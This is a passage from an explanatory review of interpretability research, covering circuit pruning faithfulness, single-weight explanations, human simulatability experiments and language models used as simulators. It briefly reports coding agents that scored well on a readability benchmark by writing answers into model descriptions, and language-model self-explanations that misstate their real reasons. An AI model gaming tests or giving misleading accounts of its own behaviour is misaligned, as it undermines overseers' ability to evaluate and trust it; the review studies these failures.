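
An alternative that takes less compute starts from the dense model's weights. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) approximates a weight matrix W by a product AB, where A and B are mostly zeros. Each column of A and the matching row of B define a new unit that reads a few of the original inputs and writes to a few of the original outputs. The method fits A and B to reproduce W's outputs on sample text, using less than 1 percent of the data that transcoders needed for the same accuracy.

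They applied this to single matrices in models with up to 27 billion parameters and, after some further training, to all 48 attention and MLP matrices of the smallest GPT-2 at once. The resulting circuits needed fewer connections than those from transcoders. But the new units still read from and write to the dense model's channels, which may have no clear meaning, so a small circuit of this kind may still be hard to read.

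### Do the pruned circuits match the model?

Pruning can produce a circuit that performs a task without showing how the model performs it. Earlier work had found that switching off parts of an untrained image network with random weights could make it perform well. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) looked for the same problem in weight-sparse transformers.

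Drori trained two-layer models on simple stories and mostly reproduced the original result. The sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense model on two tasks, and two of the three sparse models did on a third. The circuits looked readable as well. But four findings suggest that they don't match what the models do:

- **A nonsense task.** After "when leo ran to the beach," the model should continue with "he". Drori changed the correct answer to "is" for male names and "when" for female names, which no story would teach. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95 percent of the time. The real task needed about 10 nodes.
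- **Missing attention.** In the original model, one head attends strongly to the name. In the pruned circuit, the same head attends equally to every token and relies on values that are large only at names.
- **Changed roles.** One node distinguishes questions from statements in the pruned circuit. In the original model, its activation at the end of a sentence does not depend on whether the sentence is a question.
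- **Different answers on new prompts.** In "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", the pronoun refers to the first person. Drori pruned the model using only prompts with one male and one female name, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the opposite gender to the second name. The original model was right on 89 percent of such prompts and on 81 percent of prompts with two names of the same gender, so it could not have been relying on the second name. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 reached the target loss, and many of those circuits got almost every same-gender prompt wrong.

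These failures are possible because switching off a node changes the calculation as well as simplifying it. A model with 1,000 nodes has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible circuits, and pruning searches among them for one that scores well, so it can remove a set of nodes whose effects cancel. The normalisation steps make this easier because they amplify the weak signal that a few remaining nodes produce. Holding the normalisation factors at their original values led to larger circuits. It improved the answers on same-gender prompts in one model and worsened them in another.

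A commenter on Drori's post reported similar problems with a different kind of circuit and proposed a harder test. The researcher chooses which nodes to keep, and an adversary then chooses which of the others to switch off to make the loss as high as possible. A circuit that depends on a lucky cancellation should fail this test.

Drori set the removed nodes to zero because this gave smaller circuits, whereas Gao and colleagues had used averages. Drori acknowledges that averages might have given more faithful circuits, though these would have needed about 100 nodes for the pronoun task. Another commenter disagreed about which method gives smaller circuits, writing that "in our experiments we generally found the opposite", but called the evidence that nodes and attention patterns change after pruning "very crisp".

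Gao and colleagues had already conceded that their circuits were not fully faithful. Causal scrubbing, a stricter standard, requires a circuit to keep working when each supposedly irrelevant node takes values from random other texts. Gao and colleagues fixed these nodes at their averages instead. They argued that this was still unlikely to make a model look more interpretable than it is, because unnatural activations should usually harm performance. Drori's nonsense circuit shows that pruning can find exceptions, at least when removed nodes are set to zero. The bracket circuit has better support because it predicted mistakes that the unpruned model then made. Drori also attributes the problem to the pruning method and does not count it against sparse training itself.

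### Describing one weight at a time

One can avoid the search for a circuit by removing a single weight from an otherwise complete model. In July 2026, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, did this for large samples of MLP weights and asked when each weight matters. Their automated pipeline has three stages:

1. It sets the weight to zero, runs the model on a large body of text and measures how much each next-token prediction changes.
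2. It collects the positions that account for 90 percent of the total change, with eight tokens of context on each side, and gives them to a language model. The language model writes 100 candidate rules as short Python functions, such as "the current token is 'import' or 'from'".
3. It tests each rule by restoring the weight only at the positions where the rule holds, and then only where it does not.

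Let L be the complete model's loss, L₀ its loss without the weight, and L_f its loss when the weight is restored only where rule f holds. Then

recovery = 1 − (L_f − L) ÷ (L₀ − L)

The inverse is calculated the same way as recovery, but with the weight restored only where the rule does not hold. The rule's score is the smaller of recovery and 1 − inverse. For one weight in OpenAI's sparse model, the "import" or "from" rule had a recovery of 100 percent and an inverse of 0, so the weight matters at those two words and almost nowhere else.

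A weight counts as interpretable if its best rule scores at least 0.75 and holds at no more than half of all positions. Without the second condition, a rule that always holds would get a perfect score even though it is uninformative. A rule that holds at a random half of the positions would score about 0.5.

With 100 candidate rules, one might fit the text by luck, so Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim cut their text into 12 slices, chose the best rule on one slice and tested it on others. The first column of figures below uses the slice used to choose the rule, and the second uses one new slice. The third counts a weight only if its average score over ten new slices is high enough and clearly above the noise.

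| Model | Original slice | One new slice | Ten new slices |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's sparse model, Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model, stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model, stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense), general text | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

An earlier version, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, gives 17 to 35 percent for sparse models and 5 to 9 percent for dense ones. These are the figures for one new slice.

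The comparison between Drori's two models is the most informative because they have the same architecture and training text. Sparse models have more weights with large individual effects, which are easier to measure, but the sparse models also did better among weights with effects of similar size. The exact percentages are less certain than the ranking, because changing the language model that writes the rules moved the rates by up to 30 percentage points but didn't change the order of the four models.

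The rates also depend on what the rules can express. One weight in the circuit for quotation marks helps stop the model from closing a string too early. For this weight, the best rule that looked only at the current token scored −0.98, while a rule that could look back eight tokens scored 0.83. The pipeline could not use rules about the meaning of a sentence, so it may have missed some weights that have a simple description.

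### From one task to the whole model

Describing single weights comes closer to explaining the whole model because it doesn't require choosing a task first. The circuit diagram for quotation marks, for example, includes only two connections into MLP units, from channel 207 to unit 863 and from channel 205 to unit 2790. Their rules score 0.99 and 0.98 on ordinary Python code, so both connections have a clear role beyond the test prompts. But unit 2790 also reads channel 316, through a weight that the diagram leaves out. The best rule for that weight scores only 0.34, so a list of all the weights would include it and mark it as unexplained.

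The weights are also the same for every input, unlike an attribution graph. They avoid the interference found in a cross-layer transcoder's virtual weights because most pairs of units have no direct connection. The forum post *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* gives this as the main advantage of sparse weights.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim say that the great majority of parameters in the sparse models have explanations, but that majority includes the zeros, which make up 98 or 99 percent of the weights and do nothing. At least 85 percent of the nonzero weights had no rule that passed the strictest test. A rule also describes only when a weight matters, not what it contributes. For instance, one unit responds to numbers, and its nine input weights have separate rules for numbers with one, two or three digits. Someone who knew all nine rules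 would still have to work out how the unit adds those inputs and what later layers do with the result.

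## Testing whether people can simulate a model

Someone who can read every weight or rule in a model may still be unable to work out what it will do. Researchers test Lipton's simulatability in practice by asking people to predict a model's outputs.

There are two standard tests. In forward simulation, a person sees a new input, such as a loan application, and predicts the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees an input and the model's output for it, then predicts the output after a change to the input, such as an extra £5,000 of debt.

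People can do well on either test by knowing the task rather than the model. If a loan model is right about 85 percent of applicants, someone who always knows the right decision will match the model 85 percent of the time without knowing anything about it. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, use four controls to separate the effect of an explanation from other influences:

1. They choose inputs so that the model is right on half of them and wrong on the other half. Someone who only knows the right answers then scores 50 percent.
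2. They measure each person's accuracy before and after the person sees explanations, using the same examples both times.
3. In the forward test, they don't test people on the inputs they explained, because many explanations reveal the output. LIME, for instance, displays the predicted probability.
4. They require an answer to every question, so that an explanation that covers only a few easy cases doesn't get an inflated score.

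In their counterfactual test, the output changes for half of the inputs, so always predicting "no change" also scores 50 percent.

### Following a model step by step

The most direct forward test gives people the whole model and asks them to run it. For *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019), Slack, Friedler and colleagues recruited 1,000 people online and analysed the answers of the 930 who passed an attention check and said they had tried. Each person worked through a decision tree, a logistic regression and a neural network with three hidden units. The models had two to five invented inputs with names such as "a" and "b", so outside knowledge could not help.

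People received the tree as a diagram and the other two models as worksheets with a blank for each step of arithmetic. After working out one output, they saw the same input with one number changed and gave a new answer. They could look at their earlier calculations but didn't get a new worksheet. All the answers were yes or no, so a guess had a 50% chance of being right.

| Model | Right on original input | Right on changed input | Right on both |
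| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Small neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

People did best with trees, but almost a quarter still got the tree wrong with all the steps in front of them. With the network, their answers for the changed input were not significantly better than guessing. Slack and colleagues treat these tasks as a minimum requirement for simulating a model. Passing them may only show that a person did the arithmetic correctly.

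They also counted the comparisons, look-ups and arithmetic operations each model performs on an input. In their example tree, a path with five tests takes 17 operations and one with ten takes 32. People took longer as the count rose, and some spent over 30 minutes on a network. Trees were the only models for which accuracy clearly fell as the count rose, perhaps because the other models covered a narrower range of counts or because some people never understood the worksheets. Slack and colleagues suggest that people may struggle beyond about 100 operations. Only the networks needed that many, so the difficulty could come from the type of model instead of its size.

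Questions about groups of inputs require more than running a model once. Bastani and colleagues asked 46 graduate students with a background in machine learning about two surrogates for a random forest that predicted diabetes risk. One surrogate was an extracted tree with 31 nodes, and the other was a much shorter rule list. The five questions included which patients a hospital should encourage to stop smoking to reduce their predicted risk.

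The students were more accurate with the tree, even though it was larger. One question about the list required seeing that only its first three lines mattered for patients taking arthritis medication, and 65 percent of the students got it right, compared with 91 percent for the corresponding question about the tree. This fits the earlier point that a rule in a list depends on all the rules above it. In a second comparison, about a controller that balances a pole on a moving cart, the students did about equally well with a tree and with a set of rules.

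A correct answer about a surrogate can still be wrong about the target model. Bastani and colleagues could check four of the diabetes questions against the forest itself. The tree's answers matched the forest's on all four, and the rule list's matched on three. This is a very small sample, but the check matters because mistakes in reading add to mistakes in copying. Suppose readers answer questions about a surrogate correctly 91 percent of the time, and the surrogate matches the target on 90 percent of yes-no questions. If the two kinds of mistake are independent, readers will be right about the target only about 83 percent of the time.

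### A clear model and its mistakes

People may also want to simulate a model so that they can use it better. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a linear model. Some people saw the model's formula, and others saw only its predictions. The model used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, but for ordinary apartments both versions gave the same prediction when rounded to the nearest $100,000.

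In the first two experiments, with 1,250 and 750 people, participants guessed the model's prediction, saw its actual prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. People shown the two-feature formula guessed the model's predictions best. People shown the eight-feature formula did worst, worse even than those who saw no formula.

Being able to predict the model did not lead people to use it better. On ordinary apartments, people followed the clear two-feature model no more closely than the hidden eight-feature one. They would have been more accurate on average if they had adopted the model's prediction.

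Seeing the formula also made it harder for people to correct one of the model's mistakes. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. People who saw the formula lowered the price less than people who did not. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that people without the formula wrongly expected the model to adjust for the odd layout, so they guessed that its prediction would be lower than it was. They then stayed closer to that guess when they estimated the price themselves, so being worse at simulating the model may have helped them correct it.

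The later experiments suggest that this is only part of the explanation. In the third, 1,000 people estimated every price before they saw the model, and the formula no longer put them at a disadvantage. In the fourth, none of the 800 people had to guess the model's prediction, but those who saw the formula again corrected the prediction less. A warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms removed the difference. People therefore seem to miss odd details of an apartment when the display is full of numbers.

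The formula was still useful to the researchers, who noticed its large weight on bathrooms and used it to design apartments that the model would overprice. An auditor does similar work when studying a whole model to look for inputs where it might fail. The participants were laypeople who saw one apartment at a time, so these results are better evidence about everyday users than about auditors.

### Learning a model from explained examples

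A large model doesn't fit on one screen, so people usually have to learn about it from examples. Hase and Bansal tested whether explanations help people do this. They collected 2,166 predictions from 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. In one task, the students predicted whether a model would classify a film review as positive or negative, and in the other, whether it would classify a person as earning more than $50,000.

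In the forward test, the students studied 16 examples with the model's outputs and predicted its outputs on new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the outputs again. The counterfactual test also had one round without explanations and one with them.

Only two of the five types of explanation clearly improved accuracy in any test. LIME raised accuracy on the income data by 11.3 percentage points. Prototype explanations, which show the learned example most similar to the input, raised accuracy on counterfactual questions by 9.5 points. An explanation that combined several methods had no clear effect.

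Even the two successes are uncertain. Hase and Bansal made 20 comparisons, so they could expect about one to pass the usual 5 percent threshold by luck. Their margins of error were 8 to 13 points, so they may also have missed real benefits.

The students couldn't look back at the examples while predicting, and some said they had trouble remembering what they had learned. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) reduced this problem by giving people a test example after every two training examples. Participants could also edit the text and see how the model's output changed.

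The 173 participants worked with models that detect fake hotel reviews. People are right about 60 percent of the time on this task and the models 88 to 90 percent, so the participants couldn't rely much on their own knowledge.

One of the models was linear, with a weight for each word. People who had seen these weights as highlights during their training predicted its output correctly 54.5 percent of the time, compared with 53.1 percent for people without explanations. The difference was not significant. No explanation significantly improved predictions of a second model, which was based on BERT.

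A formula did help people predict a linear model in the apartment study, but that model was much easier to simulate. Its formula had only two weights and stayed on the screen. A linear model with a weight for every word may have thousands of weights, and people saw only those for the words in 20 reviews.

Explanations helped more when Arora and colleagues asked people to edit a review so that the model became less confident, without changing what the review said about the stay. For the BERT model, they fitted a linear surrogate that agreed with it on 88.2 percent of 13,700 other reviews. One group of participants trained with highlights from the surrogate and the 20 words it most strongly associated with each class. In tests without explanations, this group reversed the model's decision on 31.6 percent of reviews, compared with 12.4 percent for people who trained without explanations and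 7.7 percent for people who trained with LIME.

The same group was no better than the others at predicting the model's output. People can edit a review if they know a few words that push the decision one way, but to predict the output they have to weigh all the words together. A surrogate for the whole model can therefore teach people something useful without enabling them to simulate the model.

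### Why ratings are a poor guide

Students' ratings of explanations, which are much easier to collect than simulation test results, did not predict whether they then answered the counterfactual question correctly in Hase and Bansal's study. The students rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed why the system "thought what it did". For film reviews, an increase in rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change in accuracy of somewhere between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points. On the income data, the combined explanations had an average rating of 5.1, second only to LIME, but raised accuracy by only 0.3 points.

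This is likely because people who rate an explanation already know the output and judge whether the explanation fits it. To predict the output for a changed input, they need to know which changes would alter the output. In one of Hase and Bansal's examples, the model rated a review of a "bittersweet film" as positive, and an explanation gave the word "bittersweet" as a sufficient condition for that rating. The altered review replaced "bittersweet" with "teary" and changed two other words. The condition no longer applied, so it didn't help people predict that the output would become negative. Across all the methods, only 7 of 13 answers were right.

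Explanations can also make people more confident without making them much more accurate. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's yes-or-no answers to follow-up questions. When people saw GPT-4's explanation of its first answer, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4 to 63.4 percent. One participant read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs and wrongly concluded that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous.

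The ratings of Steerling-8B's concept names have a similar limitation, since nobody had to predict what the model would write.

### Language models as simulators

Studies with people are slow and expensive, so researchers increasingly ask a language model to make the predictions. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested the explanations that 18 language models gave of their own answers. Five other models predicted how each of the 18 would answer 7,000 altered questions, both with and without seeing the explanation. They made 1.26 million predictions in total, almost 600 times as many as Hase and Bansal collected.

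Most of the questions came from tables of data, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and the altered version differed in one or two features. Mayne and colleagues measure the benefit of an explanation as a share of the largest possible improvement:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raises accuracy from 70 to 79 percent, it achieves 9 of the 30 percentage points of possible improvement, a normalised gain of 30 percent. The 18 models' explanations produced normalised gains of 11 to 37 percent. A model's own explanations also helped more than explanations written by other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger.

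However, 5 to 15 percent of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it would not take active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

*Would this change your answer?* (2026) found that explanations from two Qwen models did not help any of five simulators, which ranged from a small open model to Claude Opus 4.8. After additional training, the Qwen models' explanations helped weak simulators but misled strong ones, because the explanations contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong. The paper suggests that its different tasks may explain why its results are less favourable than those of Mayne and colleagues.

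Knowledge of the model is also harder to separate from knowledge of the task when the simulator knows the task well. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) warns the simulator in its instructions that assuming the other model answers correctly won't work. A stricter control is to test whether one model's explanation helps predict a different model's answers.

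*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) tested how well a simulator could predict models' answers, using 1,204 pairs of questions about Wikipedia passages. Reading Llama 3's step-by-step reasoning raised the simulator's accuracy by 24.0 points when it predicted Llama 3's answers, and by an average of 18.2 points when it predicted other models' answers. So roughly three-quarters of the benefit may have come from information about the passage rather than about Llama 3.

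They also found that the content of an explanation mattered more than its style. Quoting the sentence that most influenced Llama 3's answer raised accuracy by 16.9 points. When another language model rewrote the same kind of evidence as fluent prose, the gain was only 1.7 points.

Language models may also help to test answers longer than a yes or no. People can't list every text they would expect a model to write, so *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) breaks the model's output into small pieces of information and estimates which of them a reader would have expected.

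### Readable to an AI, but not necessarily to a person

Language models are not a reliable substitute for people in these tests. In the study of GPT-4's yes-or-no answers, Hong and Roth also used two language models as simulators. Explanations raised the weaker model's accuracy by about 31 points and the stronger one's by about 15, compared with 2 points for people. These figures aren't fully comparable, because the human study used only some of the questions and the language models did not have to guess every time. But on the questions that people answered, the language model's predictions matched theirs only about 60 percent of the time, and random guesses would match about half the time.

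The difference matters even more if developers design models for an AI to read. In *Agentic-imodels*, Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026) gave a language model the printed description of a model for tabular data and asked it questions, such as what the model would predict for a given input. On 157 questions held back during development, the language model answered 69 percent correctly for an ordinary linear regression, 66 percent for a tree with at most eight leaves, 49 percent for an EBM, and 17 percent for the foundation model TabPFN.

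They then had coding agents invent models that would score well on both readability and accuracy. One of these, HingeEBM, predicted almost as well as TabPFN and got 71 percent on the reading test. Some other models scored well on the development questions only because the agents had written the answers into the printed descriptions.

HingeEBM's description is also simpler than the model, because it prints a single slope for each feature while the model predicts with a more precise calculation. Anyone who reads the description is therefore reading a surrogate, even though the model looks intrinsically interpretable. In eight of the ten evolved models that Singh and colleagues examined, the agents had optimised the display separately from the predictor.

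Singh and colleagues say it is unclear how well their test measures readability for people. People can simulate only small models because they calculate slowly and forget things. A language model that can run code, however, could execute a large network from its printed weights and get every output right, so the test would no longer distinguish a readable model from an unreadable one. A language model's success can show that a description contains enough information to predict the target, but not that a person could find and use that information.

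In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025), Kim, Hewitt and colleagues propose that language models act as teachers. A model would track what a person understands and help them form a more accurate idea of how the model works. They warn that this may be unsuitable for high-stakes safety work if the model might be deceptive. Evaluating the method would also require people, because their responses shape the conversation and the method is meant to improve their understanding.
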